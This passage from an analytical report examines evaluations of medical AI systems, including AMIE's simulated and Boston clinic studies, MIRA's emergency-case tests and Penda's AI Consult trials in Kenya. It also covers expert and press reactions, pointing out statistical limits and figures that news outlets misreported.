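The question also supplies her illnesses and her other medicines. A doctor has to find these out, decide whether to prescribe anything, pick the drug, and check later whether it worked. A reviewer of actual orders, as in the MIRA study, can notice errors that don't show up in a choice among four options, such as a missing stop date or a duplicate drug. RxQA also scores every wrong answer zero, whether the mistake would leave a patient slightly undertreated or stop their breathing.

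The team chose questions that a language model had answered incorrectly, and many concern drugs that a primary care physician seldom prescribes, so the physicians' 57% with the label likewise does not mean that doctors get four in ten prescriptions wrong. In practice, doctors can also ask a pharmacist, and ordering software often fills in standard doses and warns of interactions. Palepu and colleagues present the physicians' scores as a baseline for comparing AI systems and say they do not measure real-world competence.

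A system that outscores physicians on RxQA may still do worse than physicians in a consultation. Google's co-clinician scored 12 points higher on the test than the physicians had when they could consult the drug label. But in simulated video consultations, it scored 75 out of 100 for clinical reasoning, while a different group of primary care physicians scored 90, according to *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026).

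## Tests of AI with images and real patients

In the two *Nature* studies, neither system had to look at medical images or question real patients. Google has also tested AMIE with medical images and with patients at a Boston clinic. In Kenya, a tool built on GPT-4o, the model behind MIRA, has checked clinicians' decisions during patient visits.

### AMIE with photos, heart tracings and documents

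Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that can request and interpret images during a chat. Their paper, *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, was published in *Nature Medicine* in May 2026. This version of AMIE runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash without fine-tuning. The software guides AMIE through taking a history, giving a diagnosis and plan, and then answering the patient's questions. If a patient mentions a rash, AMIE asks for a photo and may ask for another from a different angle or in better light.

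The team again compared AMIE with primary care physicians, this time 19 of them, in typed chats with patient actors across 105 scenarios. Three specialists from a group of 18 graded each consultation. The scenarios involved skin photos from a public dataset contributed by internet users, electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity) from a public database, and documents such as laboratory reports that the scenario writers had made up. The team chose skin photos and ECGs that experts had found ambiguous, and wrote histories so that neither the image nor the history was enough by itself. In half of the ECG and document cases, the actor sent a smartphone photo of a computer screen.

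The specialists rated AMIE above the physicians on 7 of 9 criteria for handling images and documents, and on 29 of 32 other criteria. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were also more accurate overall, but when the team analysed each type of material separately, the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only for documents. Documents such as laboratory reports are mostly text, which a language model should read well. AMIE's lead on skin photos and ECGs could be due to chance, although there were also fewer scenarios, which made a difference harder to detect.

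AMIE seems to be weak on ECGs. In separate simulated conversations that Gemini graded, its first diagnosis was correct in 98% of document cases but only 28% of ECG cases.

The specialists nevertheless preferred AMIE's interpretation of all three types of material, perhaps partly because AMIE described what it saw. In one scenario, the patient sends photos of an arm. AMIE summarises the photos and relates them to what the patient has said, while the physician uses them without comment. Such a description may reassure a patient that the doctor has looked at the right spot. But, as in the management study, physicians may lose marks for not typing everything they know.

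Poor image quality made both AMIE and the physicians less accurate, but it affected AMIE less. Both sometimes reported findings that were not in the image, at similar rates.

The photos and ECGs came from real people, but the team wrote the patient histories afterwards to fit them, so the histories may not match what those people actually had. The team also warns that AMIE's fixed phases could be too rigid if a patient mentions an allergy after hearing the plan. In August 2026, Google announced a version of AMIE for live video consultations, which was also tested in simulated settings (Palepu, 2026, *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*).

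### What different studies of real patients can prove

Researchers run a feasibility study to find out whether patients will take part, whether the software runs reliably and whether serious problems are common. Often every participant gets the new tool, so there is no comparison group to show whether the patients would have done just as well without it.

In a quality improvement study, a health provider changes its own routine and measures the effect, often while still adjusting the change. This can show that care improved at that provider, but staff usually get training and encouragement along with a new tool, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tool.

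A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets the tool, so the groups should be similar at the start. The researchers choose the main outcome in advance. If the groups' results then differ by more than luck would explain, that is good evidence that the tool caused the difference. The evidence applies only to the outcome measured, and a trial that is too small can miss a real benefit or a rare harm.

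### AMIE before appointments at a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025. The study took place at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital whose old records supplied MIRA's cases. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the study's publication in *The Lancet* in October 2026.

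The participants were adults with an urgent care appointment for a single complaint, and clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care. The team excluded pregnant patients and patients with mental health complaints. Participants had to speak English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone. The team paid them $25 for the chat and later raised the payment to $50 because recruitment was slow.

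The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the patients the team approached, 140 agreed by phone, 114 started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 went on to their appointment. Twelve of the 14 unfinished chats involved technical problems or departures from the study's rules. In the other two, one patient turned out to want help with a pregnancy and the other with a mental health problem, both of which the study excluded. Their charts gave different reasons for the visits, a mismatch that would not arise with scripted patient actors.

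The participants were younger than the clinic's usual patients. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits in the period, but only 39% of participants gave their age as 50 or over.

Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The team then sent the doctor a transcript and summary. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but neither the patient nor the doctor saw it, so the study did not test the effects of following it. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 chats, then on the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

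### How often the supervisors stepped in

A board-certified internist watched each chat through a shared screen. This supervisor had to stop the chat if the patient was at immediate risk of harming themselves or others, if the chat caused serious distress or could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No supervisor stopped a chat for any of these reasons. After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and corrected any errors.

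In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues describe three cases in which the supervisor added something or corrected AMIE. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE when it referred to a past operation as a future one. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers the published study, reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

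The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which is encouraging, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate reaches 3.6%, or 36 stops per thousand patients. The supervisors' remarks are just as important. Two of the three in the preprint concerned emergencies, and nobody would have added them if the system had been working alone. Since no participant needed emergency care, the study cannot show whether AMIE would recognise someone who did. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, which may have made them less likely to test AMIE with odd requests or claims they had read online.

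### Diagnoses and plans in the clinic

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists used the patient's record to determine the final diagnosis. AMIE's list contained that diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 73 cases and first in 55 (56%).

These figures could be too high, because the doctors had received AMIE's list before the visit. In 52 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement rather than a confirming test. If a doctor adopted one of AMIE's suggestions, AMIE would get credit for a diagnosis it had helped to produce. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, but still high, so this bias probably explains only a small part of the result.

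AMIE's confidence rose as a chat went on, but it was unrelated to accuracy. A clinic therefore could not use that confidence to pick out the patients who need closer attention from a doctor.

Three physicians graded AMIE's and the doctors' diagnoses and plans in each case without being told which were which. To hide the source, the team cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length and had Gemini put all the plans into one format. This should have made AMIE's writing style less of an advantage than in the management study, but it did not hide the source completely. The graders guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases).

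AMIE and the doctors did not differ significantly in the quality of their diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of their plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. In the management study with actors, the graders rated AMIE's plans as more appropriate overall but found inappropriate tests in some of them, which is consistent with its lower score for cost-effectiveness here.

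Working conditions probably explain some of the change. In the clinic, doctors could talk with patients normally, examine most of them and read their records, while AMIE had only the chat. Most of the doctors who answered the team's survey had also read AMIE's summary, so the study mostly compared AMIE alone with doctors who had AMIE's help. It does not show how the doctors would have done without that help. With only 98 patients, the study could also have missed a real difference in quality.

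### What the patients and doctors thought

Patients had a more positive attitude towards AI after the chat, and this remained so after they saw the doctor. They generally found AMIE polite and easy to talk to, and fewer than 10% gave an unfavourable rating on any question in the main patient questionnaire. But fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

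Real patients also tended to give AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a basic limit of tests with actors. Actors have no private information at stake and no illness to worry about, so trust may matter less to them. The high ratings from actors in the management study may therefore overstate how highly real patients would rate AMIE.

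The doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits. For 16 of these, they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. For the other 44, they found AMIE helpful for preparing in 75% and somewhat harmful in one. Some compared its notes to those of a third-year medical student. Others disliked having to prepare for the same patient twice, because the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time.

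The time saved for doctors also has to be weighed against the time supervisors spent. A physician had to give each chat their full attention, so this arrangement could not relieve a shortage of doctors. A clinic would need a form of supervision that takes less of a physician's time, and the study did not test one.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

The Dresden team cited a tool called AI Consult when it proposed having MIRA check doctors' orders. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built the tool into its electronic record. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree.

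Whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the history or diagnosis, GPT-4o reviews what is there. A green tick means it found no concerns. Yellow marks advice that the clinician may open or ignore. Red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still decides what to do.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a quality improvement study by Penda and OpenAI. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the decision support tool, which makes the study stronger than many of its kind. For the other half, the software produced the same warnings but hid them. The paper gives the total as 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

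A panel of 108 physicians then reviewed the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used AI Consult. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

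The warnings were related to the quality of care but far from perfect. The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment and 34% of those that ended with a green tick.

The tool had little effect until Penda encouraged its staff to use it. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and not statistically significant. Clinicians left red warnings unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and told clinicians with the tool how they ranked in resolving warnings. The share of their visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% for clinicians without it. Those clinicians got no such feedback, so the results reflect both the software and the campaign to promote it.

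Better notes may also explain part of the improvement. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. The reviewers saw only the record, so they could count an error when a clinician asked a question but did not write it down. They also often disagreed about what was an error. The extra care or writing lengthened the median visit to 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without the tool.

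### What happened to the patients

Eight days after the visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt, but only about 38% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better. The difference was not significant.

Patients' own reports can also misrepresent the quality of care. Patients who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% compared with 12.3%). Some patients probably expected a prescription and looked for another clinic when they did not get one.

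Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had caused harm. One patient died in each group, and AI Consult had produced red warnings about both. The patient in the group without access was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician could not see the warnings. The patient in the AI group was an infant with low oxygen. Warnings were not yet appearing reliably in that group, and it is unclear whether the infant's clinician saw them.

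### The randomised trial

A separate trial followed at Penda's clinics, with patient outcomes as its main measure. PATH (2025), the non-profit health organisation that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026).

| | Quality improvement study (Korom and colleagues) | Randomised trial (Agweyu and colleagues) |
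|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | 30 January to 18 April | 22 April to 16 July |
| Clinicians with and without AI | 57 and 49 | 52 and 51 |
| Size | 39,579 visits | 9,347 patients analysed |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Extra encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and rankings | None |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

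Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The AI group did slightly better after adjustment for clinic and clinician, with an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not significant.

The direction may have changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, this imbalance can make the raw percentages misleading. But the benefit appeared only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helped patients.

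The trial's result is also consistent with the earlier fall in errors. The team had recruited enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 20 to 10 per thousand. If failures fell by 16%, as diagnostic errors had in the earlier study, there would be only about three fewer per thousand, a difference the trial was much too small to detect reliably. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per thousand, and that a trial of rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

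Physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again rated the AI group's notes higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as an improvement in decisions. But among patients with fever, antibiotic decisions were correct for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the other group. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were also no more common with AI. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, but they give reason to doubt that better notes always mean better treatment.

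Clinicians often did not follow the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial had none of the earlier study's coaching, so doing more to get clinicians to respond might have produced a larger benefit.

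Six patients died and 27 were admitted to hospital across both groups, and an independent review did not attribute any of these events to the AI. The authors caution that the trial could not rule out rare harms. The trial ran in a single private network that already audited its care closely, so the tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

A tool can still make a large difference to a few patients without changing the average much. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. Measuring how often the tool helps in this way requires a comparison across many patients.

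### Prospective studies still to come

The next major test is a nationwide randomised study by Google and Included Health, a US healthcare provider. It will assess conversational AI in real online care, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google named it as a next step when the management paper appeared in June 2026, but no results were available by early December. The study would have a comparison group, the main thing the Boston study lacked. The Kenyan trial suggests that, if the benefits are modest, the study will also need very many patients or an outcome more common than treatment failure.

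No prospective study of MIRA appears to have been announced by then. The Dresden team could start with the method Penda used for its comparison group, running MIRA in the background of a real emergency department and recording the orders it would have placed, without showing them to anyone. Such a test would use new patients and doctors' notes as they are written, before anyone knows the final diagnosis. MIRA could not question the patients, but the test would show how it performs with incomplete records without putting anyone at risk.

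## How researchers and doctors received the results

Experts who commented on the two papers in June 2026 mostly praised how the teams ran the studies but warned against applying the results to real patients. Seven gave statements in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. The American cardiologist Eric Topol compared the two systems in his newsletter.

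Of the seven, only Ignacio Miranda Gómez is listed with a hospital post, as head of a breast imaging unit in Barcelona. The others work in psychiatry research, health informatics, sociology, computational biology and AI. By early December 2026, no emergency medicine society, general practitioners' college, patient group or regulator appears to have commented publicly on the papers. Emergency doctors would have been well placed to judge whether MIRA's simulated cases resemble their own work.

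### The autopilot comparison

Kather compares AI agents with an aircraft's autopilot in EKFZ for Digital Health's *AI agent MIRA*. He says the agents can take over routine tasks, but "ultimate responsibility will always remain with the physicians".

The comparison with an autopilot describes the intended division of labour, but it makes supervision sound easier than it is. A pilot can check an autopilot against the instruments at any moment, while a doctor who approves MIRA's diagnosis may not learn for days whether it was right, and can only check it by redoing part of the work. MIRA also placed its orders in the study without anyone's approval, so the results do not show how well it would work with a doctor.

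The Dresden team made stronger claims through EKFZ for Digital Health, which states that any system for everyday clinical use must be "absolutely reliable" and fully understood. Ferber says there that AI tools must meet the highest standards of safety, transparency and reliability, and that MIRA shows they can. But MIRA missed the recorded diagnosis in 38 of the 311 shared cases, and nobody can fully explain how a language model like GPT-4o reaches an answer.

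Kather also wrote on LinkedIn that the evaluation showed "almost no severe errors" and that AI agents perform very well on difficult cases. OncoDaily reprinted the post in an article titled *Jorge Reis-Filho*, after an AI executive at AstraZeneca who shared it. The prescription reviewers found no severe errors of the kinds they looked for. But a missed pulmonary embolism is also a severe error, and MIRA got at least two pulmonary embolism cases wrong. The team also had not chosen the evaluation's cases for their difficulty.

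Google was more cautious in its announcement, where Schaekermann wrote that AI "could someday support medical care" and give physicians more time with patients. The study did not measure physicians' time. The paper describes AMIE as "not ready for real-world translation", according to the Financial Times article *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice*.

The outside experts agreed that doctors should stay in charge. Catherine Pope, a professor of medical sociology at Oxford, said many people will argue that these systems cannot replace the human side of care. None of the experts discussed who would be liable if a doctor approved a wrong order from MIRA or rejected a correct one. A reader of Topol's newsletter wondered whether hospitals, insurers and lawyers might one day expect doctors to get a second opinion from AI. A doctor who overruled the AI might then have to justify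 doing so, even if the doctor were still legally responsible.

### Guidelines and records as the measure of good care

Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, argued that the AMIE comparison was lopsided. Google designed AMIE to find guidelines and build its plans around them, and the specialists then graded how well the plans followed guidelines. Doctors can depart from a guideline when they have good reason. Jacko also thought that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans, not in clinical correctness.

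The grades only partly support Jacko's second point. AMIE did have its largest lead in the precision of treatments, and its plans had significantly fewer serious errors only at the third visit. But AMIE also led by more than 20 percentage points at every visit in recommending appropriate treatments, which is about correctness.

Topol illustrates the difference in precision in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*. A physician wrote that the patient should get an antibiotic. AMIE named amoxicillin, gave the dose and a seven-day course, and added a check for penicillin allergy. AMIE's version is clearly more useful, though in a clinic the physician would have had to name the drug and dose anyway.

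Topol's main worry is that AMIE follows guidelines too closely. Guidelines are written for most patients and cannot allow for one person's fears, past experiences or costs. Many also rest on expert opinion instead of strong evidence. Alfonso Valencia, director of life sciences at the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre, said that following guidelines so closely may or may not help in practice, where flexibility matters. The Boston clinic study gives this worry some support, because its doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did.

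Jacko raised a related objection to the MIRA study. Several of its measures reward MIRA for reproducing what the Boston hospital recorded, which is not necessarily the best care. Some also favour whoever orders or lists more. For example, the supplementary information of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* reports that MIRA listed 95.2% of the medicines that patients took at home, while the board-certified physicians listed only 12.5%, even when "continue home medications" earned full credit. The Dresden team attributes this gap mainly to priorities, since emergency doctors often leave the full list until later or to colleagues, and says the result does not prove that AI is clinically superior.

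In the 37 appendicitis cases with a recorded operation, MIRA matched the recorded procedure every time, and the board-certified physicians matched it in 27. Topol called MIRA's result impressive. But some patients with uncomplicated appendicitis can take antibiotics instead of having surgery, so a physician whose choice didn't match the record had not necessarily made a mistake.

### Blood tests and the source of MIRA's lead

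Wei Xing, an assistant professor at Sheffield, argued that MIRA's lead came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. Xing said the gap between MIRA and the doctors was smallest in pneumonia and urinary tract infection, two of the most common reasons for emergency visits.

The published counts contradict this. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians, in percentage points, was:

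| Disease | MIRA's lead |
|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 19 |
| Pancreatitis | 17 |
| Urinary tract infection | 16 |
| Appendicitis | 12 |
| Diverticulitis | 7 |
| Cholecystitis | 4 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 |

MIRA led by 30 cases overall, with 12 of them from pneumonia and urinary tract infection combined and another 12 from appendicitis and pancreatitis combined. The numbers for each disease are too small for a firm ranking, but they don't suggest that MIRA's advantage disappears in the two common infections. Xing was right that MIRA's accuracy was lowest for those infections.

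Xing also pointed out that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and that the extra information could itself explain its higher accuracy. Topol gives the figures as 51% for MIRA and 28% for the doctors, which appear to be the shares of the hospital's recorded blood values that each requested. MIRA therefore ordered far more than the study's doctors, but only about half of what the Boston doctors had ordered.

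Extra blood tests could plausibly explain MIRA's lead in pancreatitis, which doctors often diagnose from a blood enzyme. They explain its lead in pneumonia less well, because that diagnosis depends heavily on a chest image.

Topol considered the extra blood tests less of a problem because MIRA ordered fewer scans. MIRA requested fewer scans that were not in the record than the board-certified physicians did. But it also left out more of the scans that were in the record in 45 cases, while the physicians left out more in 22. Some of the scans MIRA didn't order may therefore have been useful.

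Xing also complained that the AMIE paper "goes back to a fully simulated setting" without addressing the doctors' more practical plans in the Boston clinic. But Google ran the simulated consultations before the clinic study began, although the results were published later.

But the complaint about the missing result is fair. In the AMIE paper's supplementary information, Google's team says the clinic study found plans of similar quality, with no significant differences in appropriateness or safety, but leaves out the two measures on which the doctors did better.

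### What outsiders can check

Valencia argued that other researchers must be able to use a system before anyone can trust its results. The Dresden team has published MIRA's code, but Google has not published AMIE's, and Valencia concluded that people cannot rely on AMIE.

MIRA is only partly open, because it runs on GPT-4o, a closed model owned by OpenAI. Researchers can inspect MIRA's tools and instructions, but not GPT-4o or its training data, and they can repeat the original experiment only while OpenAI offers the same model. Kather wrote on LinkedIn that hospitals must make sure they keep access to the underlying models. He also wrote that the Dresden group contributed to the field with far less than 0.01% of Google's research budget. That was possible partly because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model.

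Valencia and Midhun Parakkal Unni, an AI researcher at Sheffield, warned that a model may have seen the test data during training. Unni thought this might matter less in practice, because many new cases resemble earlier ones. But remembering a particular patient's discharge letter would not help a model treat a new patient, and a test on old public records cannot fully distinguish this kind of recall from useful knowledge learned from similar patients.

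### The result that "won't age well"

The Decoder says in its headline that one result suggests the technology "won't age well". The result comes from a simulation in which AMIE's two-agent structure helped Gemini 1.5 Flash but added little to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Decoder concludes that such scaffolding, the software and instructions around a language model, makes up for a weak model's faults but becomes a needless burden when a stronger model arrives.

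The argument is strongest for AMIE's fine-tuning, which lowered its management scores even on the old model. Google left fine-tuning out of the later version of AMIE that interprets images but kept a structured conversation.

The evidence is weaker for searching guidelines. The Decoder writes that a stronger model can by itself reason in a structured way, cite guidelines and avoid inventing facts, but the simulation's grading did not cover guideline use.

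The Decoder also says the structure gave the older model the large performance boost described in the study. But the study mainly compared the system with physicians, not with a plain model. In the simulation, the structure barely changed how often plain Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote an appropriate plan.

The newer model did better in the simulation, but Google's engineering around the model may lose its value. The headline could wrongly give the impression that AI will become worse at planning care.

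MIRA's team did not run a comparable test. The Decoder expects MIRA's connection to hospital software to remain useful, which seems right because even a much better model needs a way to enter an order. The detailed instructions for the Plan tool are more like AMIE's scaffolding. The team could run a newer model on the 574 cases with and without those instructions to see whether it still needs them.

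In OncoDaily, Reis-Filho draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the two papers. He takes the similar findings of an academic group and Google as a sign that progress now depends on scaffolding, tools and thorough evaluation. The AMIE simulation is evidence against his claim about scaffolding. He has a stronger case on evaluation, which he considers MIRA's most important contribution, because researchers can use the same cases to test each new model at every step from medical history to treatment.

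### Newer models and old safety results

Topol called the models in both studies "already obsolete". Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford, said the work was roughly two years old and that versions built on newer models might be more capable. Oliver has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind for other work and leads a study with the company as an industry partner, but the AMIE simulation supports his point about newer models.

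Even if replacing MIRA's models raised its average scores, the old safety results would not necessarily apply to the new system. A physician checked prescriptions that MIRA had written for 56 patients, and MIRA correctly kept in hospital 38 constructed patients who needed admission, but both tests used the original models. A new model might make fewer mistakes overall but make a dangerous kind that the old one never did. AMIE's fine-tuning, for example, improved its history-taking but made its plans worse, so anyone who measured only history-taking would have thought the new version was better.

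A hospital would therefore have to repeat the safety tests whenever the model changed. Much of this would take little effort for MIRA, because software can replay the cases and compare the results with the physicians' earlier answers, but a physician would still have to check the prescriptions. Repeating the AMIE study would require patient actors and specialist graders. Later models may also have been trained on the scenarios that Google agreed to release, which could raise their scores without improving their medical skill.

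Topol would like a randomised trial with three groups of patients, one treated by AI alone, one by clinicians alone and one by both together. The trial in Kenya compared only the last two. He does not expect a three-group trial soon, because it would be hard to fund and the models are still improving quickly. Researchers could allow updates during a trial if each new version first passed the same safety tests, but they would then measure the average effect of several systems.

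### What the headlines said

The most misleading claim in the Financial Times report is that the studies suggest specialist health tools can give better medical advice than general consumer AI models. Neither main experiment compared the two, and in Google's additional tests, newer general models matched or beat AMIE.

The report also leads with pancreatic cancer and pneumonia as diseases in which MIRA outperformed physicians, although MIRA only tied with the board-certified physicians on pancreatic cancer. Other outlets made the mistake worse when they retold the story. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence is already surpassing doctors in diagnostic accuracy*, which cites the Financial Times, refers to "severe forms of pneumonia" and "unprecedented precision". The accuracy score did not account for severity, and MIRA performed worst on pneumonia. The headline also omits that the study was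 a simulation.

Nature Asia's mistaken reference to a "panel of six physicians" spread in a similar way. The Financial Times repeated it. Zhao's *《自然》刊登研究：AI在给出诊断和治疗决策可以媲美甚至超越医生*, a Chinese report based on the newspaper's story, changed the panel to six specialists. The 78.1% figure is for the four board-certified physicians.

The Financial Times also gave MIRA's accuracy as 87.1% instead of 87.8%, which may be more than a typing error. In 311 cases, 87.1% is 271 correct diagnoses, two fewer than the 273 in the comparison with the board-certified physicians. Starting from 271, the published disagreements with the mixed-experience cohort give:

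271 − 64 + 14 = 221 correct diagnoses, or 71.1%

The Decoder reported the same score for that cohort, and it would account for the two otherwise unexplained diagnoses. MIRA's scores may have differed slightly between the two comparisons, perhaps because the LLM judge graded its answers twice. The newspaper would then have combined MIRA's score from one comparison with the physicians' score from the other.

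pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that AMIE's results met the criteria for non-inferiority, although neither the preprint nor the peer review file gives a margin. The Decoder and Topol both repeat that misleading or foreign-language patients did not affect MIRA's performance, although its accuracy fell in all six versions of that test. Topol also gives AMIE's agreement with guidelines as 100%, compared with 86% for the physicians. Those are the figures for citing guidelines in treatment plans at the third visit. For following them, the figures were 97% and 79%.

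The headline of The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* also states the main limitation, that none of the patients were real. This is true of the people in the conversations, though MIRA's cases came from real patients' records. The article wrongly says AMIE was compared with 21 British general practitioners, when they worked in Canada and India. It also says MIRA ordered roughly twice as many tests as the doctors, but that was true only of blood tests.
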